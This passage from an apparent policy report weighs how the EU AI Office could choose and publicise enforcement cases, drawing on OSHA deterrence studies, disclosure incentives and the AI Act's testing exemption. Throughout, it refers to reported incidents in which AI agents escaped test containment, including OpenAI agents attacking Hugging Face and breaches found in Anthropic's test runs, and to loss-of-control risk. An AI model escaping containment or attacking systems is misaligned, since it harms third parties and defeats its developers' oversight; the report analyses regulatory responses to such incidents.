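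The office cannot tell from any of these sources whether the yearly probability is above or below 3%. The sources measure different events over different periods, and most of their results would change with a different panel.

The score can still be useful. An official who thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely should use the average, 5%, and choose B over C. Averaging favours rare catastrophes because a few high guesses can raise the average a lot, as they did in the survey of AI researchers, where the mean estimate was more than three times the median. If the true figure is close to 3%, choosing between B and C matters little, because a month spent on either prevents about the same amount of harm.

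### What the score leaves out

C's €200 million a year is at least as uncertain as the probability of catastrophe. The figure might come from valuing the harm to 20,000 people at €10,000 each. If the office used €50,000 per person instead, C would score 6.0, and B would need a 15% yearly probability of catastrophe to overtake it.

Some people would object to putting any price on a harm. A woman whose face appears in a sexualised image has a right to privacy and dignity, and it doesn't depend on how much she would pay to keep the image off the internet. If it did, poorer people's rights would be worth less. Saeri and colleagues had the same difficulty when they put deaths, money and democracy on one scale. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and concede that lasting authoritarian rule, which their scale puts with one million deaths, might belong with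 100 million.

This is a strong objection to treating the score as exact, but the office's choices imply a price even if it refuses to set one, and writing the price down at least lets other people object to it. If the office chose B over C at a 2% probability and accepted the other figures, it would in effect be valuing the harm at less than about €6,700 a person.

The score also gives recoverable and permanent harm the same weight. The office could count permanent harm double, which would lower the threshold at which B overtakes C from 3% to 1.5%. But C's harm may be permanent too, since sexualised images can keep circulating long after the tool stops making them. If C's harm also counts double, the threshold returns to 3%.

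Irreversibility is a better argument for B. Uuk and colleagues point out that loss of control might be permanent, whereas the evidence about it can improve, so they recommend steady investment in ways of testing models. B would give the office some of that evidence while there was still time to use it. The score leaves this benefit out, so it probably undervalues B.

A single figure of €20 billion also hides the worst outcomes. Economists call losses fat-tailed when a few enormous events make up a large part of the total. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2030 if AI progress is rapid and a 0.08% chance if it is slow. The slow case works out to less than 0.02% a year, but a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so even at €1 million a life, the expected loss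 is around €140 billion a year.

With a loss this large, B would match C if it prevented only 0.05% of it. Nobody can say whether checking how companies contain their agents would prevent 0.05% of the loss or 0.005%, yet the ranking would depend on the answer. The office could cap the losses it counts, but it would then ignore the losses above the cap, which are the ones that worry people who put loss of control first.

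The worst case doesn't always account for most of the expected loss. In the Lloyd's model, the $16 trillion version is so unlikely that it contributes only about $19 billion of the $140 billion expected loss. For AI, nobody knows how quickly the probability falls as the losses get larger.

Finally, staff can adjust the numbers until they get the answer they want. If they want to bring the famous case, they can raise A's share from 5% to 9%, and at a 2% probability it will score 0.9 and pass B. It would be very hard to prove them wrong, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. The office could make the numbers harder to manipulate by having people who don't work on a case estimate what it would prevent. It could also publish the thresholds along with the scores, because an outsider can dispute the claim that B beats C if the yearly risk is above 3%, but has little basis for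 disputing a score of 0.8 alone.

### Guaranteeing each kind of harm some staff

The office could avoid some of these problems by reserving a minimum share of its staff time for each kind of harm and using the score only to choose between projects that address the same kind of harm. This is close to what Lazaro Cabrera asked for.

The score is also more trustworthy when it compares projects of the same kind. A and B address the same loss, so its disputed probability and its size cancel out. To choose between them, the office only needs to judge how much each would prevent and how long it would take. It will often misjudge both, but it can improve with experience, whereas it may never learn the true probability of a catastrophe.

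The cost of a guarantee depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. If the office reserved 25 months for catastrophic risks and 25 for harm to individuals, it would choose B and C. At a 2% probability of catastrophe, it would have chosen them anyway, so the guarantee would cost nothing. At 10%, it would otherwise have chosen A and B, which would prevent €340 million of harm a year. B and C would prevent €270 million, so the guarantee would cost €70 million a year in harm not prevented.

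With a third guarantee, of 20 months for transparency duties such as publishing training-data summaries, the office would prevent much less harm, because B would no longer fit and it would have to do A, C and D. These would prevent €60 million of harm a year instead of €78 million at a 2% probability, and €140 million instead of €340 million at 10%. Two broad guarantees therefore seem to protect against a wrong guess about the probability while sacrificing fairly little, but a guarantee for every risk on the Commission's list could leave no room for the most useful project.

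A small share of staff is also hard to use. A tenth of the 38-person safety team is fewer than four people, who would struggle to bring a case against a company the size of Google. In some years the reserved staff might have no good case to work on and bring a weak one to justify their jobs. And once a risk has its own team, the team's supporters will fight to keep it, even if the danger has shrunk.

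The office could deal with some of this by keeping the guarantees small, reviewing them every year and returning unused time to the common pool after six months. Somebody would still have to decide how large the guarantees should be. That decision can't be made from probability estimates alone, because it is partly a judgement about whose protection matters most. Politicians should make it openly rather than leave it to the officials who score the cases.

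## Whether visible enforcement changes what companies do

In the hypothetical example, pursuing one publicised breakout was a better use of time than checking every leading provider, but only if the case frightened other companies into tightening their own tests. Economists call this effect on other companies general deterrence, and the effect on the punished company specific deterrence.

### What a company expects to pay

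The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with the penalty it expects:

expected penalty = chance of being caught and punished × size of the sanction

Suppose a company could save €20 million by not sealing its test environments properly, and the fine for this would be €500 million. If the company thinks it has a 2% chance of paying the fine, the expected penalty is €10 million, so breaking the rule is cheaper. Complying becomes cheaper once the company puts that chance above 4%. At 5%, for example, the expected penalty is €25 million.

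In this model, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment, and it costs the regulator much less than hiring investigators. But the law caps the fine, and no fine deters a company that is sure nobody will catch it.

Companies act on how likely they think punishment is, which may be far from the true likelihood. If a regulator punished three companies in secret, the true chance of punishment would rise, but the perceived chance would not change. Publicity can raise the perceived chance, especially among managers who have never heard of the regulator punishing anyone.

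Publicity can also add to the sanction, because customers, staff and investors may react to the news. A regulator needs to know which of these is happening. If companies behave better because they expect to be caught, the effect will probably fade unless more cases follow. If they fear for their reputations, the effect depends on whether anyone with power over them cares about the news.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

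The best evidence on publicity comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff was $40,000, a factory with a $41,000 fine was probably about as dangerous as one with a $39,000 fine, but only the first was supposed to get a press release. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so companies couldn't try to stay just below it.

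Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* also examines about 21,600 later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector as, and within 5 kilometres of, a workplace whose fine was close to the cutoff. Inspectors found an average of 2.2 violations per visit if that fine was just below the cutoff, and about 0.6 fewer if it was just above.

That understates the effect of a press release, because regional offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only about 26 percentage points. After adjusting for this, Johnson estimated that a release led to 1.7 fewer violations per visit, a fall of 73%. Workplaces near those just above the cutoff also had fewer accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital. Such accidents are hard to hide, so the improvement was probably real.

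The study's best-known figure is that one press release has the same effect as 210 inspections. The figure in the draft was 40, and most of the increase seems to come from counting a larger area. In the draft, Johnson counted about 20 inspections within 5 kilometres and estimated that a release did at least twice as much good as inspecting each of those workplaces. For the published figure, as he explained in Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, he counted 311 inspections within 31 miles (50 kilometres). Violations there fell by about 30%, compared with 48% after a typical inspection. (These rounded numbers give about 194.) So 210 is better read as "a great many" than as a precise number. OSHA also had to inspect a workplace and impose a large fine before it could issue a release.

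Two former heads of OSHA disagreed about the result when Safety+Health asked them. David Michaels, who ran the agency while it used the policy, found the result convincing. Edwin Foulke, an earlier head, thought too many other things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. Comparing employers on either side of the cutoff deals with much of this objection, because those other things should be about the same in both groups. The effect also disappeared when Johnson tried cutoffs that OSHA had never used. Foulke also pointed out that an employer with 100 lesser violations and a small fine got no press release, though it might be a more dangerous place to work than one that did. Johnson's results don't show whether the size of the fine was the best way to choose which employers to publicise.

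Johnson doubts that the releases worked by making employers expect more inspections or fines. If employers had been learning which rules OSHA cared about, they would mainly have fixed the violations the release described, but they fixed others at least as much. In a small sample, publicised workplaces also seem to have improved more than workplaces fined nearly the same amount without publicity, even though both groups had just learned that OSHA would fine them.

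A release led to 3.9 fewer violations per visit where unions were relatively common but made no detectable difference elsewhere. Johnson concludes that employers improved partly because workers could use the publicity to demand safer conditions. In Becker's terms, publicity raised the penalty more than the perceived chance of being penalized. In Johnson's 2022 slides on *Regulation by Shaming*, the effect is also larger where local newspapers are strong.

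Other research gives more weight to the regulator's reputation. Johnson reports that Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that violations fell across a state after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined a company there, but not detectably after it inspected a company without fining it. They inferred that a fine changes what other companies expect from the agency. If AI companies respond the same way, the AI Office's requests for information may do little to deter violations, however much press they get, until one leads to a penalty.

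The evidence on naming and shaming in general is less clear-cut than Johnson's results. In *Shaming and Compliance*, a review of that evidence, Van Erp warns that the practice has various effects that are hard to predict and control.

### Inspections that nobody heard about

Inspections can also work without publicity. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), which was testimony to Congress, describes a study by Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, who also wrote the press-release study. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterward, and their injury costs fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, and the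 researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

Random selection matters because regulators often inspect a workplace after a bad accident, and injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not an inspector comes. Without random selection, an agency could easily credit its inspections with that fall. However, the US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the evidence only as "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The study also doesn't measure any effect on firms that feared an inspection but didn't have one.

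Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined a federal OSHA programme that assigned some inspections at random. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by inspecting those workplaces. It could have done nearly as well by inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted injuries.

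In practice, OSHA favoured workplaces with bad injury records, which show where people got hurt in the past, though conditions may have changed since. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, in The Regulatory Review, puts the benefit OSHA missed at up to 16,000 injuries prevented and nearly $1 billion over a decade. This supports the Millco example from the case for planned supervision, in which the regulator gained most by choosing the firm that would respond best.

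The 9% figure is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports that the main test the researchers had committed to in advance covered 13,251 workplaces and found a 4% fall for each workplace that OSHA actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The test was conservative because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the comparison group too, which probably explains part of the gap between 4% and 9%. The doubling from better targeting was calculated from past data, and OSHA has not tried that targeting in the field.

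*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better, and the researchers suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong plants.

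When officials chose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections that officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The researchers also found that officials knew fairly little about how much each plant polluted, so they could have done even better with more monitoring.

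This may be compatible with the Californian result, even though random inspections did a lot of good there. The Californian agency drew its random sample only from dangerous industries, so it had already done some of the targeting. The two regulators also faced different problems, and an ordinary inspection may reduce injuries more readily than it reduces pollution.

The Gujarat study gives the AI Office a reason to let officials depart from a scoring formula in some cases. It gives little support for choosing cases based on news coverage, because the officials in the study used their discretion to visit plants they thought were dirty. Hampton's random checks would still show whether officials' suspicions are correct, but the office shouldn't expect those checks alone to prevent much harm.

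### Choosing by plan and publicising the results

The press-release study supports publicity, and the inspection studies support careful targeting. A regulator can do both, because it chooses cases before it publicises the results. Of the inspections with fines near the cutoff, OSHA had planned about 42%, and most of the rest followed complaints, referrals or serious accidents. OSHA then used the size of the fine to decide whether to publicise the case. Johnson didn't test whether OSHA should have chosen workplaces to inspect on the basis of their fame.

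An obscure case may even deter more than a famous one, once the regulator announces it. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is already widely known, so other companies would learn from a case against OpenAI only how the office treats a widely reported escape. If the office announced that it had found an unreported escape in another company's test logs, every company with something similar in its own logs would have reason to think it was more likely to be caught. If all the office's cases began as newspaper stories, companies might reasonably conclude that they could avoid enforcement by keeping incidents out of the news.

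So the office could choose cases by its own scores and announce every finished case above a set level of seriousness. A fixed rule would stop officials from publicising only the cases that make them look good. They should name a company only after they have reached a finding. The workplaces in Johnson's study had already been fined, but a company named at the start of an investigation may turn out to have done nothing wrong.

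### Why a count of cases can mislead

A regulator that wants to look active can do more of whatever people count. The SEC, the US financial markets regulator, had been announcing record numbers of enforcement cases. According to The Intercept (2015), it counted some offenders two or three times, and its totals for fines included money that other agencies had ordered and penalties that nobody paid. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) removed the double counting and found that core enforcement had stayed about level since 2002, despite the 2008 financial crisis.

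The totals also obscured a shift towards strict-liability violations, which Velikonja describes in the abstract that JD Supra reproduces. These violations are easier to prosecute because the agency doesn't have to prove intent. In September, the last month of its financial year, the SEC tended to bring a rush of cases to beat the previous year's count. Defence lawyers told InvestmentNews, in *SEC using ‘flawed metrics’ to report enforcement actions*, that the agency was keen to settle at that time of year. A company that knows this can wait until September and ask for better terms.

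Insurance Journal's *Study Alleges SEC Inflates Enforcement Statistics* (2015) reports that Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's head of enforcement, disagreed with several of the study's observations. Velikonja attributes the alleged inflation to more than vanity. Congress can cut an agency's budget for missing its targets, so officials have a reason to report numbers that protect their ability to enforce the law.

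The AI Office could easily end up in the same position, since its 38 proposed posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It wrote to about 30 companies in August. If it counted each letter as an enforcement action, it could claim about 30 in its first month, but the letters would not show that any test environment had become safer. If it also counted a request for information, a model evaluation and a fine separately, one case against OpenAI would count as three. Cases about missing training-data summaries would be the easiest to add, because an official can prove that a summary is missing by checking the company's website.

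Successful enforcement can make the number of reported incidents rise. Levine mentions that in the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The plants were very unlikely to have become twice as dangerous, but anyone who judged OSHA by reported injuries would have thought the fines had failed.

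A better measure for the AI Office would compare what companies report with what officials find themselves. If officials examined 50 randomly chosen test runs and found ten escapes, six of which the company had already recorded, its recording rate would be 60%. A rise to 90% the next year would mean the company had become more honest or more observant. The number of escapes in those 50 runs would separately measure how well the company contained its agents.

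### Whether punishing disclosure leads to silence

OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, so an employer couldn't avoid a press release by keeping quiet. The AI Office relies much more on what companies tell it, so if it mostly punishes those that come forward, others may decide to say nothing.

Becker's model can describe this choice too. A company that has discovered an escape will do better to disclose it if:

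penalty after disclosing < chance of discovery × penalty after staying silent

Suppose the company expects to pay €50 million if it discloses the escape. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the office will find out and fine it €200 million. Silence then has an expected cost of €20 million, so it is cheaper. The office could change that by lowering the fine for disclosure below €20 million, raising the chance of discovery above 25%, or raising the fine for silence above €500 million. Real companies also think about lawsuits, their reputation and whether their staff will talk.

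Aviation has the best-known system for protecting people who report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports in 1976.

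NASA removes the names from reports before it shares what it has learned. If the FAA hears of a violation in some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not had another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still record that a violation took place.

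Similar limits would give OpenAI little protection, because its agents had attacked another company, but they would protect an engineer who reported that an agent had escaped a test and that somebody had stopped it in time. Aviation is therefore a good model for handling near misses, but it gives little support for leniency towards companies whose models have done real damage.

AI companies would be much harder to keep anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but anyone in the industry could guess which company had run a test with 1,200 agents. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is closer to what the AI Office needs. An airline that promptly discloses an inadvertent violation and fixes it can usually avoid a fine, even though the FAA knows which airline it is.

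OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their breaches before the public knew, and the Indian Express quotes an official who expected them to send more information afterwards. If the office proceeds against these two companies first and takes no action against a more secretive rival, they could become less open with it. Their lawyers would probably want to check every future briefing beforehand.

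Still, their disclosures may not have been as voluntary as they seem. Hugging Face had already gone public, so OpenAI had good reason to expect the truth to come out. Both companies were also bound by the Code's reporting deadlines, and they briefed the Commission before it could fine them. Google disclosed its incident in September, after the power to fine had begun, which is slightly better evidence that companies will still come forward. But the office hadn't fined anyone by then.

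Supporters of firm enforcement reply that the law shouldn't leave disclosure to goodwill. If companies must report incidents and face a separate penalty for hiding them, staying silent is no longer the safe choice. OSHA's record-keeping fines offer some support for this. Reported injuries doubled across the industry after the agency fined only a few plants. This simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other contributing causes, but it is hard to explain a doubling without the fines.

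A penalty for failing to report incidents only works if the regulator can find out what a company left out. OSHA can compare an employer's injury log with what workers say. When an AI agent escapes from a test, there may be no witnesses outside the company, so an AI regulator would need to inspect test logs and protect employees who report incidents. It would also need a clear reporting duty to enforce. It can punish a company for hiding a serious incident more easily than for not disclosing a near miss that no rule required the company to report promptly.

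For serious incidents, the office could therefore say in advance that prompt and complete reports will lower a fine and concealment will raise it. For near misses, it could promise that a report alone will never lead to a fine, as long as the company fixes the problem. It shouldn't offer full immunity for serious incidents, because a company could then contain its agents badly, report every escape on time and never be fined.

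In competition law, the Commission can already waive the entire fine for the first cartel member to confess. This works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI company usually has no accomplices, but its victims, outside testers and engineers can reveal an incident.

### From thousands of workplaces to about ten companies

OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections in 2016 and still reached less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Many managers had probably never thought much about OSHA until they read about a neighbouring company's fine. The leading AI companies, by contrast, already know that the AI Office is watching them. They employ lawyers to follow it, they read about one another constantly, and the office has already been in touch with most of them. But they don't know whether it will punish anyone, so they could learn much more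 from its first penalty than from another press release.

Publicity may also add less to the sanction for AI companies. OSHA's fines were small, which is one reason bad press could matter more than the fine itself. Johnson leaves open whether publicity would still have the stronger effect where fines are much higher, as they are under the AI Act. The leading AI companies already get a lot of bad press, and nobody knows who would fill the role that unions played in OSHA's case. Engineers might, since they are hard to replace, and so might business customers who worry about their own data. If neither group reacts, a critical headline may have little effect on a company.

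Deterrence is most useful when a regulator can't inspect everyone, but the AI Office can inspect all of the leading providers, since there are only about ten. It would probably gain more from checking how each of them contains its agents than from punishing one and hoping the other nine respond. The case for visible enforcement is better for the many smaller companies that make chatbots and image tools. The office will never inspect most of those it is responsible for, and some may not realise that it could. But Johnson found no effect on workplaces in other sectors, so a fine for OpenAI over escaped agents may not worry the maker of a companion app. The office would do better to publicise a case against a similar app.

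Any of this would be very hard to measure among the ten companies. If they had 20 known escapes a year between them, a 9% fall, like the one in the OSHA studies, would mean about two fewer. Luck alone could easily move the total by four or five in either direction. A 73% fall would be easier to notice, but it might be because companies ran fewer tests or reported fewer escapes. If OpenAI had fewer escapes in the year after a case against it, that might just be the usual return to normal after a bad year.

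The office could learn more from the smaller companies. To find out whether warning letters work, it could list 200 chatbot makers, write to a random half about a duty such as telling users they are talking to a machine, and test all 200 chatbots three months later. The other half would get their letters after the test.

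## Whether cases opened quickly hold up

A fine for one AI company won't worry the others for long if a court cancels it. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably appeal against any large fine, and under the AI Act the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the AI Office opens a case in a hurry, it may make mistakes that the company's lawyers will use on appeal years later.

A case is durable if its facts, legal basis and procedure withstand an appeal and its remedy lasts. The regulator needs legal authority over the company and the period in question, a duty that covers what the company did, evidence gathered lawfully, and a procedure that gives the company a fair chance to reply. Somebody also has to be able to check the remedy. An inspector would struggle to tell whether a company had obeyed an order to "test more safely", but could find out whether a test environment was connected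 to the internet.

The Commission may lack jurisdiction to fine OpenAI and Anthropic over the 2026 hacks, because the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches all happened before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to fine model providers. The companies' lawyers will probably argue that nobody can fine them for what they did before the power existed. The Commission could point out that their duties had applied since August 2025, or argue that their poor risk assessments continued after 2 August 2026. It doesn't matter that both companies are American, because they sell their models in the EU.

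The OpenAI case has better evidence than the Anthropic case. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, so the victim has its own record of the attack. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Unless the AI Office examines the logs of those runs, it has to take Anthropic's word that there were only three. It can't use Article 91 to demand documents from Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, because that article covers only the provider of the model.

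### How the Commission runs a case

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. They let the Commission request information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings, so it can do much of the investigating first.

To evaluate a model, the Commission adopts a decision specifying what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the model's weights, access to the servers that run the model, and at least as much access as the company's own staff have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

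The Commission can hire outside experts for this, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to experts it considers unqualified or biased. Few people outside the leading companies know their models well, and some of those few have worked for one of the companies. An office in a hurry could easily choose an expert whose independence the company will attack in court.

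After the Commission opens proceedings, a case that leads to a fine goes through these steps:

1. The Commission sends the company its preliminary findings.
2. As soon as it has the findings, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets the documents that the findings cite, with other people's secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the other evidence in full, but they can't share it with the company. They have a week to ask for versions that it can read.
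3. The company replies to the findings in writing. The Commission must allow at least 21 days for this, and the company can ask for longer if it gives reasons before the deadline.
4. The Commission decides on a fine. If it finds no grounds for one, it closes the case by a formal decision.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company gave it misleading information, broke a binding promise, or makes a model whose systemic risks have changed significantly.

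Anyone who volunteers documents accepts that the accused company may get access to them. Hugging Face might therefore hesitate to hand over its security records, even though the rules protect its secrets.

The Commission doesn't have to rush a case to meet its deadline, because it has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. That period starts again whenever it takes a step such as requesting information, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. For the July attack, the Commission's questions in autumn 2026 would have moved the deadline from July 2031 to autumn 2031, and further steps could move it as far as July 2036.

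The Commission also has no deadline for finishing a case. In its first case under the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The biggest legal dispute is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which says the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

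Constantin reports that some unnamed lawyers think this puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious, telling Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation that depends on concepts such as "placing on the market". A company whose unreleased model breaks into a server hasn't placed a product on the market.

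A Commission official told Euronews that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether the Act reaches that far as an open question, and Punto Informatico expects the official's broad interpretation to cause the first legal clashes.

The Act's wording offers little support for this interpretation. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use as part of its business. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is very different from OpenAI supplying Hugging Face with a model. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help either, because the Act defines it as testing that a company does to gather data about a system used for its intended purpose. Anthropic's tests come closer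 because they ran on the live internet, though nobody had meant them to.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. KultureGeek also points to this duty. The Commission told Soares that the obligations apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On this view, OpenAI would have breached this duty by failing to assess and reduce the risk of an escape, and the attack would be evidence of that failure.

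The companies can answer that Article 2(8) excludes testing from the whole Act, including Article 55, and that a company becomes the provider of a model only when it puts that model on the market. The Commission could reply that the word "development" would then mean very little.

A court might choose a reading between the two, under which a company has no obligations for a model it never releases but is responsible for how it developed one it does release. The outcome would then depend on whether the models in these tests were already on sale or went on sale later. The Commission should establish that before it opens proceedings.

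The Commission should also settle on one interpretation. In September it said that providers' obligations cover a model's entire life, but the official quoted in October said that it wouldn't apply the rules during testing. The statements are compatible if the official was describing when the Commission will step in, rather than when the duties begin, but a company's lawyers would still quote one against the other.

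Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether an AI company should be able to defend itself just by saying that it didn't want the incident to happen. That shouldn't be enough in a case about risk assessment, where the office would ask what the company expected its agents to do and what it did to stop them.

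A court could decide the dispute either way, but the Commission would be more likely to win a case about poor risk assessment than one that depends on how an escape affected the market.

### Three earlier AI cases

Regulators have announced AI cases that later failed. The table covers three, including one that began within days of an incident.

| | OpenAI in Italy | Clearview AI in the UK | Rytr in the US |
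|---|---|---|---|
| First publicity | March 2023, after a data leak from ChatGPT | January 2020, in the New York Times | September 2024, when the regulator announced the case |
| First formal step | Emergency order, 30 March 2023 | Investigation, July 2020 | Complaint and proposed settlement, September 2024 |
| Main decision | €15 million fine, announced December 2024 | £7.5 million fine and an order to delete data, May 2022 | Final order, December 2024 |
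| Result on review | Court of Rome annulled the fine, March 2026 | One tribunal overturned the decision in October 2023; a higher one ruled for the regulator in October 2025 | The regulator set aside its own order, December 2025 |
| What decided the result | A court ruling on the fine, with haste an unlikely cause | Law | A change of government |

The Italian case began after a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. About ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante then listed what the company would have to change. ChatGPT came back on 28 April, and by then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notice, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and begun asking users to confirm their age.

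The fine took much longer than the emergency order, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine. The annulment alone doesn't show whether the problem lay in the Garante's legal argument, evidence or procedure. Haste is an unlikely explanation, since the Garante spent more than a year and a half on the case after its emergency order. It also lost some authority through the delay, because OpenAI set up its European base in Ireland in the meantime and the Garante had to refer any continuing breaches to the Irish regulator.

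Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police forces could search them by face. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office investigated for nearly two years before fining it. Clearview appealed, arguing that it served only law enforcement and government bodies outside the UK. The First-tier Tribunal agreed that this put its work outside UK data protection law.

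The Upper Tribunal disagreed two years later. It held that a private company is still subject to the law when its customers are foreign governments, and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than five years after the ICO opened its investigation, nobody had finally decided whether the fine was justified. Both tribunals dealt mainly with how far the law reached, so a slower investigation would hardly have helped. The AI Office could face the same kind of dispute over the testing exemption.

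Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving people a way to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and the final order barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. The commissioners had split three to two, and the two Republicans objected that the complaint showed no harm from actual fake reviews and that the tool had legitimate uses.

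President Trump took office a month after the order became final. In July 2025 his administration told the FTC to review earlier orders that might hold back AI, and that December the agency set the Rytr order aside, saying that the complaint hadn't shown a breach of the law and that the order burdened innovation. The change of government decided the result, but the weak evidence of harm made the order easier to attack. Rytr had settled, so no court had upheld the order.

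Three cases are too few to establish how often quick cases fail, and these three are well known partly because they went wrong. To estimate the failure rate, a researcher would have to list every AI case that regulators opened over several years, record how soon each followed the first publicity, and compare the outcomes on appeal. Even then, regulators may act fastest when the breach is obvious, which would make quick cases look more durable than they are.

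Still, the three cases give little evidence that speed is the main danger. The quickest action, Italy's emergency order, led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month. The decisions that were later overturned had problems that a longer investigation might not have fixed.

### Political pressure

The FTC dropped the Rytr order after its leadership changed. The European Commission's leaders serve until late 2029, so such a sudden reversal is less likely there, although a case opened in 2027 could still be in court when their successors take office. For now, most of the pressure on the Commission comes from another government.

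Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, he threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs.

The Commission has continued to fine American companies. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that after the €890 million fine in July 2026, Google changed its search results so that they no longer favored its other services. A company can apparently comply with an EU decision even while its country's president is attacking that decision. But the Commission may find it harder to keep fining American companies if the threatened tariffs would hurt European carmakers or farmers, who have nothing to do with AI.

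Whatever the Commission does about OpenAI and Anthropic, someone will see it as political. If it opens proceedings in December, Trump can say Europe's first AI cases are both against American companies. If it waits until January, critics can say it gave in to him, even if officials only wanted more time to read the replies that arrived on 24 November.

The best protection is to write down the criteria and the date beforehand. The office could also put the same questions about containment to Mistral, which is French, and to the Chinese developers it has already written to. If it then proceeded only against American companies, it could show how their answers differed from the others'.

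These records would matter in court too. EU judges can annul a decision if an authority used its powers for a purpose other than the one the law intended. Companies rarely prove this because they need objective evidence of the hidden purpose, but a note showing that officials changed a case's priority after a call from a politician would help them do so.

Officials' public statements can also weaken a case. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. OpenAI's lawyers could cite these remarks as a sign that the Commission had made up its mind before it asked about the incidents. They would probably need much more to win, but the Commission gains little by giving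 them the argument.

Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Commission must back the office politically so it can act immediately. The office needs that backing when a foreign president threatens tariffs, but it would be weaker in court if the same politicians also told it which companies to pursue.

### Interim measures

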